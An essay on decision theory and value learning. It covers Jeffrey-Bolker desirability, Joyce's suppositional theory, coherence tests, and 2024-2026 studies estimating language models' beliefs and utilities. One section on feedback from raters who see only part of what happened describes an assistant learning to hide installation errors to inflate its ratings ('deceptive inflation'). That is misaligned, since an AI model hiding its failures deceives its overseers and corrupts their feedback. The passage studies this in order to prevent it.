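In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein divide what people call decision theory into a framework, which represents an agent's beliefs and desires, and a decision rule, which selects an act. They treat Jeffrey and Bolker's theory as a framework. Jeffrey first combined it with the evidential rule, but one can also combine it with a causal rule by changing how probabilities respond to the hypothesis that the agent acts. Someone who objects to acting nice in the twins' case is therefore objecting to the evidential rule, and can still assign values to propositions.

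Joyce goes further and argues that causal decision theory needs Jeffrey's account of value. Under both evidential and causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that is most desirable on the supposition that she performs it, and the two theories differ only in how she makes the supposition. Write P(X‖C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C is true. For each C, P(·‖C) must obey the laws of probability and give C probability 1, and P(X‖C) must be at least P(X and C). Applying Jeffrey's formula to these probabilities gives the desirability of X on the supposition that C is true.

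Ordinary conditional probability is one way of supposing, and it yields the evidential rule. Lewis's method, called imaging, yields a causal one. To suppose that Anna acts nice, take each world in which she acts nasty and move its probability to the most similar world in which she acts nice. Ella's act is the same in both worlds, because Anna doesn't influence it. If each twin is equally likely to act nice or nasty, the results are as follows:

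| | Chance Ella is nice if Anna is nice | Chance Ella is nice if Anna is nasty | Value of nice | Value of nasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Imaging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Joyce puts causal theory in this form mainly for partition invariance, which the causal formula with overall probabilities lacks. If Anna divided the possibilities by whether the twins act alike, with an overall probability of 0.9 that they do, that formula would give 4.5 for acting nice and 1.6 for acting nasty, the same values as evidential theory. With imaging, the chance that they act alike is 0.5 whether she supposes that she acts nice or nasty, so this division also gives 2.5 and 4.

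In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce derives these numbers from rankings. The agent ranks propositions, each under a supposition, by how likely they are and by how good they would be. For example, she compares "I get wet, supposing that I leave my umbrella at home" with "I get wet, supposing that I take it". Under each supposition, her rankings must obey Bolker's axioms, the laws of comparative probability and an axiom that keeps the two rankings consistent with each other. Further axioms connect her rankings under different suppositions. One requires a fully specified outcome to be equally good whatever she supposes, because supposing something changes her beliefs but not her basic desires.

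The theorem is that exactly one set of probabilities under suppositions then fits the rankings, and that the desirabilities are unique apart from their zero and unit. The proof first applies a version of Bolker's theorem to each supposition, which gives each its own scale of desirability. It then matches the scales. If two propositions have values of 0 and 10 under one supposition, and the propositions that rank equally with them under another have values of 2 and 7, we double the second scale and subtract 4. The other axioms ensure that this conversion also gives the right values for every other proposition, and that a chain of such matches connects all the suppositions.

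The theorem is neutral between the two rules. An evidentialist adds an axiom that makes supposing the same as conditioning, and a causal theorist adds whatever axioms she thinks describe causal beliefs. Evidentialists can also use the theorem to compare acts that an agent is certain she won't perform. Later work has kept this approach. In *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, Blackwell (2023) thinks the simplest causal version is probably one that uses Judea Pearl's do-operator, which represents an intervention from outside.

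To use the theorem, a value learner needs far more data than a ranking of news, and some of that data must be about likelihood. The axiom about fully specified outcomes also reintroduces something close to a utility function over worlds.

### What a ranking leaves open

A ranking of ordinary propositions may not contain enough information to choose acts by causal decision theory. Suppose Ella could see what Anna did and copied it nine times out of ten. Anna's probabilities and desirabilities for the four cases could be the same as before, but her acting nice would now cause Ella to act nice, so causal decision theory would recommend that Anna act nice. To tell the two situations apart, the system needs propositions about what depends on what, such as "Ella will copy whatever Anna does".

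Even with such propositions, the system has to identify which probabilities are the agent's. Clara and David, the two travellers, rank everything in the same order but have different probabilities. This difference can change which act is chosen, but it doesn't in their case, because both would go left by either rule. It also never does when one act is better under every dependency hypothesis, as acting nasty is for Anna, because both descriptions preserve that order.

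Fay and Gus, for example, are gardeners who must decide whether to plant their seedlings outside tonight. They know they can't affect the weather. The same formulas and constants that turned Clara's numbers into David's turn Fay's into Gus's.

| | Fay's probability | Fay's value | Gus's probability | Gus's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, mild night | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Plant, frost | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
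| Wait, mild night | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.2375 | −0.105 |
| Wait, frost | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.2375 | −0.105 |

Both should plant under the evidential rule. Planting has a desirability of 0.1 for Fay and 0.095 for Gus, while waiting has a desirability of −0.1 for her and −0.105 for him. The causal rule uses the overall chance of a mild night, which is 0.5 for Fay and 0.6375 for Gus. Planting has a causal value of 0.1 for Fay, but for Gus it is 0.6375 × 0.75 + 0.3625 × (−2) = −0.247, so he should wait. A system with only their shared ranking as data couldn't determine which advice to give.

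An evidentialist can reply that this is a problem only for causal theory. The evidential rule selects the highest-ranked act, which is the same under every description of the ranking, as it is for the traveller in Abram Demski's essay *probability is real and value is complex*. If there are no facts about an agent's beliefs beyond the ranking, the causal rule seems to require information that doesn't exist.

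Causal theorists can answer that the ranking is the wrong thing to consult. Fisher's smoker would also get the same advice under every description, but it would still be bad. Causal theorists can also obtain the missing information, since one well-chosen question about likelihood may be enough to tell Fay from Gus.

The evidentialist's reply also fails when a system uses its own forecast. Suppose the system knows that the chance of a mild night is 0.5 whatever the gardener does. With Fay's values, planting is worth 0.1 and waiting −0.1, so the system should plant. With Gus's values, planting is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.625 and waiting −0.105, so it should wait. The system's choice is no evidence about the weather, so the evidential and causal rules agree, and under either rule the system needs to know whether it has learned Fay's values or Gus's.

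## Eliciting values and separating them from beliefs

A system can't tell Fay from Gus by their rankings, because they rank everything alike. Numerical ratings contain more information than rankings. If a gardener can say how good a few propositions would be, on a suitable scale, a questioner can work out some of the gardener's beliefs without mentioning probability.

### Computing a belief from three valuations

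Let A and B exclude each other, and let p be P(A | A or B), the chance that A is the true one if either of them is. The averaging formula gives

V(A or B) = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(B)

Subtracting V(B) from both sides leaves p × [V(A) − V(B)] on the right, so

P(A | A or B) = [V(A or B) − V(B)] / [V(A) − V(B)]

Anna valued a picnic in Alder Park at 10, one in Buckeye Park at 4, and "Alder or Buckeye" at 9. The formula gives (9 − 4) / (10 − 4), or five sixths, so she thinks Alder is five times as likely as Buckeye. If B is the negation of A, then "A or B" is certain and the result is P(A). Anna valued a rainy walk at 4.5 and a dry walk at 8. If she values tomorrow's walk at 6.6 before hearing a forecast, her probability of rain is (6.6 − 8) / (4.5 − 8) = 0.4.

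The formula needs two propositions that differ in value, preferably by a lot. If Anna's answer of 9 is off by up to half a point, the calculated chance of Alder is between 0.75 and 0.92. If Buckeye were worth 9 to her, the right answer for "Alder or Buckeye" would be 9.83, and an error of up to half a point could give a chance anywhere from 0.33 to an impossible 1.33.

The answers must also be on a scale that averages properly. Suppose Anna rates the same three propositions at 100, 16 and 81, the squares of her earlier numbers. The order is the same, but the formula now gives 65/84, or 0.77. With enough further questions, a system could detect this distortion, because the beliefs it computed would contradict one another. Clara, the first traveller, values the city at 1, the badlands at −1 and "the city or the badlands" at 0, which gives the city a chance of 0.5. David's values are 0.667,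 −2 and 0, which give it a chance of 0.75. Both scales average properly, so a system that has only a ranking could never tell them apart, and the belief it computes depends on which numbers it picks to fit the ranking.

Ramsey's method of measuring belief with prospects such as "a bicycle if it rains, otherwise a mug" uses a formula of the same form, but he first constructed a scale of desirability. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs the steps. The first step is to find a proposition, such as a coin landing heads, that makes no difference to anything else the person cares about. If they prefer sun to snow but are indifferent between "sun if heads, snow if tails" and "snow if heads, sun if tails", they think heads has a probability of one half. Anything they like exactly as much as that gamble lies halfway between sun and snow, and further halving marks the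 scale as finely as necessary.

Ramsey did this because he didn't trust people to report how strongly they believe things. He noticed that people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of.

### Correcting beliefs while keeping values

Someone may refuse an operation because they greatly overestimate its risks. A designer may want an AI system to keep the person's wish to live but replace their estimate of the risk. To do that, the system has to know which part of the refusal comes from the wish and which from the estimate.

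Suppose L-world has a probability of 0.3 whichever path a traveller takes, and a system has this information. The system gives Clara and David this belief without changing their values for the four outcomes.

| | Left path | Right path |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05 | 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| David | 0.3 × 0.667 + 0.7 × (−0.667) = −0.267 | 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.32 |

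Clara and David both wanted to go left before the correction. Now Clara should go right, but David should still go left. As with Fay and Gus, the shared ranking doesn't determine which correction is faithful.

Ordinary learning never separates the two in this way, but the correction replaces their different probabilities with the same new ones. It also removes David's belief that his choice of path is a sign of which world he is in.

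The disagreement doesn't arise for every forecast. If the probability of L-world is q, Clara should go left when q is above 1/3 and David when it is above 2/7, so they part ways only in a narrow range that happens to include 0.3. But David's is only one of the descriptions that fit Clara's ranking. For the description with constant c, left is better when

q / (1 − q) > (1 − c²) / (2 − c²/2)

With c = 0.9 the threshold falls to about 0.11, and it approaches zero as c approaches 1 or −1. If the forecast is above 1/3, the left path is therefore the right advice under every description, and the system doesn't have to ask anything. If the forecast is lower, the right advice depends on c.

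Constructivists think there is no fact about a person's beliefs beyond their ranking. If they are right, "keep the values and correct the beliefs" is an incomplete instruction, and the designer has to choose a description. Even so, the system can ask the traveller which path they would take if they were sure that L-world had a 30% chance whichever path they took. The answer would express a preference between two gambles with known odds, a kind of preference that Jeffrey and Bolker left out of their theory.

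### Questions that separate the two

The simplest extra thing to ask for is a probability, since one number is enough to determine c. Clara's answer doesn't have to be exact. If she gives the city a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.25, the system will infer that c is 0.2 and put her threshold at 0.327 instead of 0.333. If the forecast is 0.3, the system will still give her the right advice.

People who find it awkward to state probabilities as numbers can compare likelihoods instead. David thinks the city is just as likely as getting exactly two heads in three coin tosses, which has a probability of 3/8, and Clara thinks it is less likely. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) builds a theory on such comparisons and proves that, under weak assumptions, they determine a unique probability function. Constructivists can define the comparisons by preferences between bets, as Savage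 did, while realists, whose view the paper leans towards, can use the bets only to measure them.

Preferences between conditionals would also separate values from beliefs, and *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) proves a theorem to this effect. However, people easily misunderstand questions about such preferences. The paper treats the freedom in Jeffrey's theory as a formal statement of an old philosophical problem, that observed behaviour doesn't determine what someone believes and wants.

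Bets are a traditional way to measure belief, but they can mislead when money is worth more in some circumstances than in others. Suppose everyone thinks a recession has a probability of 0.2, and an extra dollar is worth 1.5 units in a recession and 0.875 otherwise. A ticket that pays a dollar in a recession is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 units, and a dollar for certain is worth 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. The ticket will therefore sell for 30 cents, and someone who reads prices as beliefs will conclude that investors give a recession a probability of 0.3. A commenter on Abram Demski's essay about the two travellers pointed out that financial analysts work with such "risk-neutral" probabilities every day.

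An analyst can avoid the mistake only by knowing how the value of money varies from state to state. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) stresses that it isn't enough for the choices to fit a model in which money is worth the same in every state.

### Estimating what language models believe and value

These methods are easier to test on language models than on people, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions and repeat them as often as they like. In 2026 several groups tried to estimate both beliefs and utilities from models' choices.

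*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studies how much such choices can reveal. In its statistical model, an agent is more likely to choose options with higher expected utility, and a sensitivity parameter measures how reliably it does so. Beliefs and utilities affect the choices only through expected utility, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. For example, suppose an option has three possible results, with utilities 0, v and 1. The option's expected utility is 0.5 if the agent gives the results probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and v is 0.5, but also if the probabilities are 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35 and v is 0.25.

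Using lotteries with stated odds removes the agent's beliefs from the calculation. An agent that prefers the middle result for certain to a fair coin toss between the best and the worst must have a v above 0.5. Helzner proves that choices among lotteries determine the utilities and the sensitivity if the lotteries are varied enough, which requires at least as many lotteries as possible results.

The proof assumes unlimited data. In Helzner's simulations, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with lottery choices narrowed the range of uncertainty about the utilities by only 0.8% and did not measurably reduce the error. He had not designed the lotteries to measure utilities, and suggests that choices between a sure middle result and a coin toss might do better. Known odds could therefore still be useful, but the small gain is a reason to take care over sample size and the choice of questions.

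Beliefs were even harder to determine. Helzner also applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose among 30 insurance claims or 30 gambles. He described their beliefs with 64 free parameters for the claims and 96 for the gambles, but 30 items provide at most 29 independent comparisons of expected utility, so more choices among the same items could not have determined the beliefs.

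One way around this problem is to ask the model for its probabilities. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 descriptions of patients. In separate prompts, they asked how likely an illness was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They calculated which costs for missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals best explained the decisions.

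The stated probabilities matter a great deal here. If deferring is not an option, an agent should diagnose an illness of probability p when

p × cost of a missed illness > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

A model that diagnoses an illness once its stated probability reaches 0.2 treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, if it acts on that probability. If the belief it acts on in those cases is 0.4, the same decisions imply that it treats a missed illness as only one and a half times as bad.

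Yamin and colleagues also asked the models which costs they used. The table shows how often each model made the best decision under its stated costs and under the costs fitted to its choices.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the case | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
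| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The fitted costs did much better for three of the models and barely better for Llama. They had an advantage, since Yamin and colleagues apparently estimated them from the same decisions, but two cost ratios leave little room to overfit a large number of cases. A value learner that only asked these models what they cared about would often have predicted their decisions badly.

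Consistent answers don't guarantee that stated preferences will guide behaviour either. The utilities in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted held-out choices well, but the paper reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour in other tasks.

Yamin and colleagues then tried to correct the models' beliefs by putting the true probability of illness in the prompt. If this had changed only the beliefs, the fitted costs would have predicted how much the decisions improved. But the predicted and actual improvements were weakly negatively correlated (−0.26). When they fitted new costs to the decisions made with the true probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models were now less inclined to defer, as if deferring had become more costly.

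The same thing happened when the prompt contained the model's own earlier estimate, so the change can't be due only to better information. Including any explicit probability in the prompt seems to have altered how the models decided. For these models, correcting a belief through the prompt also changed the values their choices revealed.

### Can one trust the stated probabilities?

Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. This doesn't rule out a systematic difference, like the one between 0.2 and 0.4 above, which wouldn't cancel out the way random errors largely do.

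*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which Yamin and colleagues also used. If a stated probability contains everything the model knows about the outcome, the model's decisions should provide no further information about it. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of being ill and diagnoses half of them. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than the others, it was using information that the stated 30% left out.

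Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, separated beliefs from values by specifying the values in the prompt. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision under stated payoffs. For example, if the payoffs make a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, the model should act whenever its probability is above 20%. Its decision then indicates whether its probability is above that threshold, whatever its own values are.

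In the most capable models, a single number per case predicted the answers to all the questions well. Smolin and Wilder interpret this number as a degree of belief. One stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers. This measure depends only on how well the cases are ordered, so a model whose probabilities were all too high could still have scored well. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted close to the instructed threshold however the prompt presented the payoffs, which is better evidence that the numbers mean what they should. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described the same decision as a bet.

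For strong models, asking for a probability appears to be a reasonable way to measure belief, at least on yes-or-no questions. It is best to ask in the same conversation as the decision, because the answer can change with the reasoning that precedes it. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability, differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This variation had little effect in Yamin and colleagues' study, where averaging five separate reports changed the fitted cost ratios by less than 2%.

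Mistakes can also look like preferences. A player that takes a quick gain may care little about later rounds or may have failed to think about them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a multi-round game to estimate a model's utilities along with its tendency to repeat itself, plan only one step ahead and make random errors. However, the method assumes a particular strategy for the other player. If the language model expected a different one, its mistaken expectation could show up in the estimates as an unusual preference.

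### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people rating an AI system often can't see everything it did. Their rating is then the desirability of what they saw, calculated with their own beliefs about the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a system learns from such ratings.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the rater, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −7, and no attempt 0. An empty log means that the assistant either hid a failure or didn't try. If the rater sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, they give it a rating of 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7.

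| The assistant's policy | Average rating | Actual average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.65 | −0.5 |
| Don't install | −0.7 | 0 |

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden failures most of all. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. An overly suspicious rater causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant does a worse job to look good, for instance by filling the log with details that the rater would rather not read. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that is best by the ratings but not truly best must do at least one of these things, compared with a truly best policy that is not best by the ratings.

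Taking the rater's beliefs into account may not be enough to identify their values, even if those beliefs are known perfectly. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched error messages off. If the rater thinks it had switched them off in 10% of such cases, a rating of 6 fits a value of 6 for both kinds of success. It also fits a value of 5 for a success with error messages on and 15 for a success with them off, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. A system that learned the second pair of values would still hide errors. Lang and colleagues call the set of changes in value that cancel out in this way the ambiguity.

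There is a proof that ratings determine the rater's values, up to a constant, exactly when there is no ambiguity, and that small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the values. In four small simulations, training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. One of the three successes was luck, because the ratings did not determine the values.

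Another possible remedy is to ask the rater to value propositions. The rater can't see whether error messages were off, but can say how good "the installation succeeded with error messages off" would be, and can separately value success with error messages on. This removes the ambiguity between the two kinds of success, even if the rater sees no more of what the assistant did. The system must still find out which kind occurred.

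In practice, people don't have beliefs about every detail of what a computer did, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a well-known experiment, raters watching a video approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball. If the system's model of the raters includes their belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can attribute their approval to grasping.

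Lang and Forré assume that each feature has a fixed value and that the value of the whole is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The ratings determine the value of the whole if the raters' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can actually occur. If raters always believe that tidy code is correct and untidy code is wrong, their ratings can't reveal what they would think of tidy code that doesn't work.

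Nobody has a list of a real person's features, so Lang and Forré propose finding a richer set of features from which one can recover that person's, perhaps inside a large AI model. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the experiments to others.

The system may also lack information about the person. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers an assistant that sees a user's words and clicks but not their goals or how they interpret its answers. The assistant can learn the user's values more accurately by estimating these from the whole conversation, but only if the estimates are good and it has enough data on preferences.

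### A language model with two measures

All these methods try to separate beliefs and values after a person or a model has combined them. Vladimir Nesov has suggested keeping them apart from the start, with one language model for probability and another for weighted desirability.

A language model already assigns a probability to every sequence of words. Nesov's algebra showed that weighted desirabilities, on a suitable scale, also obey the rules of probability, so a second model of the same kind can represent them. The desirability of a text is then the number the second model assigns to it divided by the probability the first model assigns to it. Suppose both models assign 0.010 to the opening of a story, which can continue in two ways.

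| | Probability | Weighted desirability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 1 |
| First continuation | 0.006 | 0.0075 | 1.25 |
| Second continuation | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.625 |

The opening's desirability is the weighted average of the desirabilities of its two continuations, since 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 1. This holds automatically because, in each model, the numbers for the continuations add up to the number for the opening. A system that learned desirabilities directly would have to learn to satisfy the averaging formula.

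Dividing by a very small probability makes the result sensitive to tiny errors. If the first model assigns a text a probability of one in a billion when it should have assigned two in a billion, the text's calculated desirability doubles, and a system searching for the best text would tend to find such errors. Nesov therefore suggests keeping both models close to an ordinary language model. He offers the proposal as an idea and reports no experiments.

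Texts also differ from propositions. The probability that someone writes "the patient recovers" is not the probability that the patient recovers, and many different sentences express the same proposition. Separate training data for the first model could in principle determine the probabilities that a ranking does not. But if that model learns from the internet and the second learns from Clara's preferences, the probabilities will not be hers, and the two models may be incompatible.

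Correcting a belief would also mean changing both models. Clara gives "I take the left path and reach the city" a probability of 0.25 and, on her original scale, a weighted desirability of 0.25, so its desirability is 1. If L-world has a probability of 0.3 and she is still equally likely to take either path, the corrected probability is 0.15. Leaving the weighted desirability at 0.25 would raise the desirability to 1.67, as if she had come to like the city more because she was less likely to reach it. To keep the desirability at 1, the system must also lower the weighted desirability to 0.15.

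## Testing whether learned preferences are coherent

Nesov's two language models would satisfy the averaging formula automatically. Values that a system collects by asking questions may not satisfy it, because people and models can give answers that no single set of beliefs and values would produce. Bolker's axioms describe an endlessly divisible ranking that nobody could collect, but there is an exact test of whether a finite list of answers is coherent.

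### The test for a finite list

Suppose someone has reported a desirability V(A) for each proposition A on a list. Their answers are coherent if there are a probability P and a weighted desirability Q such that

Q(A) = V(A) × P(A) for every A on the list

P and Q must both add up over mutually exclusive propositions, and P must be positive for every case. We can test this by listing the mutually exclusive cases that the list of propositions distinguishes and giving each case two unknowns, its probability and its weighted desirability. P(A) and Q(A) are sums of these unknowns and V(A) is a known number, so each condition Q(A) = V(A)P(A) is a linear equation. Standard software can find a solution or prove that none exists.

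For example, Anna's sister is about to move to Aberdeen (A), Bristol (B) or Cardiff (C), and Anna gives these answers:

| Proposition | Reported desirability |
|---|---|
| A | 10 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 4 |
| A or B | 6 |
| B or C | 1 |

By the formula for computing a belief from three valuations, the chance of A given "A or B" is 6/10, so the odds of A to B are 3 to 2. The chance of C given "B or C" is 1/4, so the odds of B to C are 3 to 1. Together these give odds of 9:6:2 for A, B and C, which determine a value that Anna hasn't reported yet:

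V(A or C) = (9 × 10 + 2 × 4) / (9 + 2) = 98/11, or about 8.9

If she says 7, she still satisfies the averaging axiom, because 7 lies between 4 and 10. But 7 implies that she considers Aberdeen and Cardiff equally likely, while her other answers imply that she considers Aberdeen four and a half times as likely as Cardiff, so no beliefs fit all six answers.

A longer list of cases gives the test many more chances to find a contradiction. Five well-chosen answers determine all the others when the list has three cases of different value, but with ten cases, nineteen answers determine the other 1,004.

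The test is harder if the system has only a ranking. A ranks above B when Q(A)/P(A) is greater than Q(B)/P(B), which means that

Q(A) × P(B) > Q(B) × P(A)

This condition multiplies unknowns by each other, so it isn't linear. If the system also collects the probabilities, P(A) and P(B) become known numbers and the condition is linear again. Anna's six propositions come in the same order whether her last answer is 7 or 8.9, so a system that kept only the order would not detect a problem.

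### How a trader could exploit the answers

Suppose Anna's answers are about money. A sealed envelope contains an unknown sum, and each answer is the price at which she will buy or sell a share in the contents, on the understanding that the deal is void unless the proposition is true. A trader who knows nothing about her sister's plans can make these deals with her:

| Trader's deal | Void unless | Cash if A | Cash if B | Cash if C |
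|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 1 share at 10 | A | +10 | | |
| Sells 4 shares at 0 | B | | 0 | |
| Sells 7 shares at 4 | C | | | +28 |
| Sells 1 share at 6 | A or B | +6 | +6 | |
| Buys 5 shares at 1 | B or C | | −5 | −5 |
| Buys 2 shares at 7 | A or C | −14 | | −14 |
| Total | | +2 | +1 | +9 |

In each city the trader buys as many shares as they sell, so the contents of the envelope don't matter, and the trader makes a profit wherever the sister goes. A standard theorem about linear inequalities implies that deals on which the trader never loses and sometimes gains exist exactly when the answers fail the test. If Anna had said 98/11 instead of 7, there would be no such deals.

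Like a money pump, the example requires something that people can trade. Most of what people value can't be traded, so in those cases the trades only illustrate the contradiction.

### Errors and scales

Nobody can report a desirability exactly, so a useful test must allow for error. If each answer may be off by up to e, the condition becomes

[V(A) − e] × P(A) ≤ Q(A) ≤ [V(A) + e] × P(A)

For any fixed e the problem is linear, so one can find the smallest e that works by trying different values. For Anna's six answers, the smallest e is about 0.42. Moving each answer by that amount gives 9.58, −0.42, 3.58, 5.58, 1.42 and 7.42, which are coherent up to rounding, although the original 7 was almost two points too low. If Anna's answers usually vary by half a point when she hears the same question again, her 7 is no evidence that anything is wrong. A system therefore has to repeat some questions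 before it can interpret the result.

Bolker's fractional linear transformations do not affect the test, because they turn any P and Q that fit the old numbers into a pair that fits the new ones. For example, V/(0.1V + 1) turns Anna's first five answers into 5, 0, 2.86, 3.75 and 0.91. The odds become 45:15:7. The predicted value of "A or C" changes from 8.9 to 4.71 and her answer changes from 7 to 4.12, so her answer still doesn't match the prediction.

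The size of the error does change, from 19% of the distance between her best and worst cases to 12%. Anyone who penalises a system in proportion to its incoherence therefore has to choose a scale first. Squaring the numbers can change whether the preferences count as coherent.

A careful person can also fail the test. Bea, who hates disappointment, values her raffle prizes by a fixed rule, but no P and Q fit her answers.

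### Turning theorems into penalties

The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes similar tests for language models in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). The tests rely on representation theorems, which show that a set of answers satisfies the axioms if and only if some probabilities or utilities explain it. A model that passes such a test therefore can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data. The tests don't require known correct answers, and researchers can generate as many questions as they like.

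Andrews uses three theorems. The one by Bruno de Finetti is about probabilities, which are coherent exactly when nobody can place bets against them that win whatever happens. The penalty for incoherence is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked.

Sydney Afriat's theorem concerns whether a shopper's purchases fit a utility function. Suppose a shopper buys basket X for £10 when basket Y would have cost £8, and on another day buys Y for £10 when X would have cost £9. The first choice suggests that the shopper prefers X and the second suggests that they prefer Y, so no sensible utility function explains both. The penalty for this inconsistency is the smallest share of the budget we would have to ignore to remove it, which here is a tenth.

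The third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers investments that pay different amounts in different circumstances. It can be used to test whether one set of beliefs and one utility function for money could explain all of an investor's choices.

The test of Anna's answers would fit the proposal, though Andrews doesn't use Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. It is exact for a finite list and uses linear programming, as the test for probabilities does. It could also be applied to answers about anything, while Andrews's joint test of beliefs and values works only for amounts of money. But it needs numerical valuations on a scale where averaging is valid, whereas Andrews's investor only has to make choices.

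### Do models' choices fit a utility function?

Most of the evidence about language models comes from simpler tests than these. A model may answer equivalent questions differently, or its answers may be inconsistent with each other even when the wording stays the same. Its answers may also be fully consistent but have no effect on what it does. These failures need different remedies, and several studies find more than one of them.

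Mazeika and colleagues found a good deal of coherence. They asked each model about each chosen pair of outcomes 20 times, ten in each order. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Utilities fitted to the choices of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that chose at random. Utilities generally fitted the choices of more capable models better.

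They also tested whether models value gambles at their expected utility. Some prompts stated the odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Others described an uncertain event, such as an upcoming election, and left the model to estimate the odds. In both cases, larger models had a smaller gap between a gamble's fitted utility and the expected utility of its outcomes. This is stronger evidence of coherence than a consistent ranking, because many sets of utilities fit the same ranking but few of them also give gambles their expected utility.

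Critics have objected that the prompt really measures which of two pieces of news the model would prefer. Suppose the options are that a person in the United States has been cured of malaria and that a person in Nigeria has. Malaria is very rare in the United States, so the first option also suggests an outbreak there. A model could therefore prefer the second without caring more about Nigerian lives than American ones.

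This matters for one of the paper's most striking claims, that models value the lives of some groups more than others. One critic reran part of the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, adding to each option what would happen to the people in the other option. The differences between nationalities and between religions became much smaller. The researchers replied that they had meant the options to be read as news, and that the new wording describes different states of the world.

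In Jeffrey's terms, "these people are saved" and "these people are saved and those people die" are different propositions. A coherent agent can value them differently, so the reply is right about coherence. But the critics are right about the interpretation, because the desirability of "these people are saved" is not the value of a life.

### Better versions of the same outcome

A good fit to a fixed list doesn't show that the values extend to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used and arranged each in a ladder with three better versions and three worse ones. A slide presentation of the paper gives the example of a person who is happy for ten minutes, with a ladder that runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt.

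When models directly compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues then had the models compare each rung with 30 other outcomes, such as saving one alligator from death, 20 times each. A better rung should win at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences of seven win rates rose or stayed level from the worst rung to the best.

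The table shows this percentage for the models tested both with and without reasoning (working through the question in writing before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

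Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5, and helped the small GPT-5.4 Nano most. Size did not reliably predict performance, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the texts they learned from.

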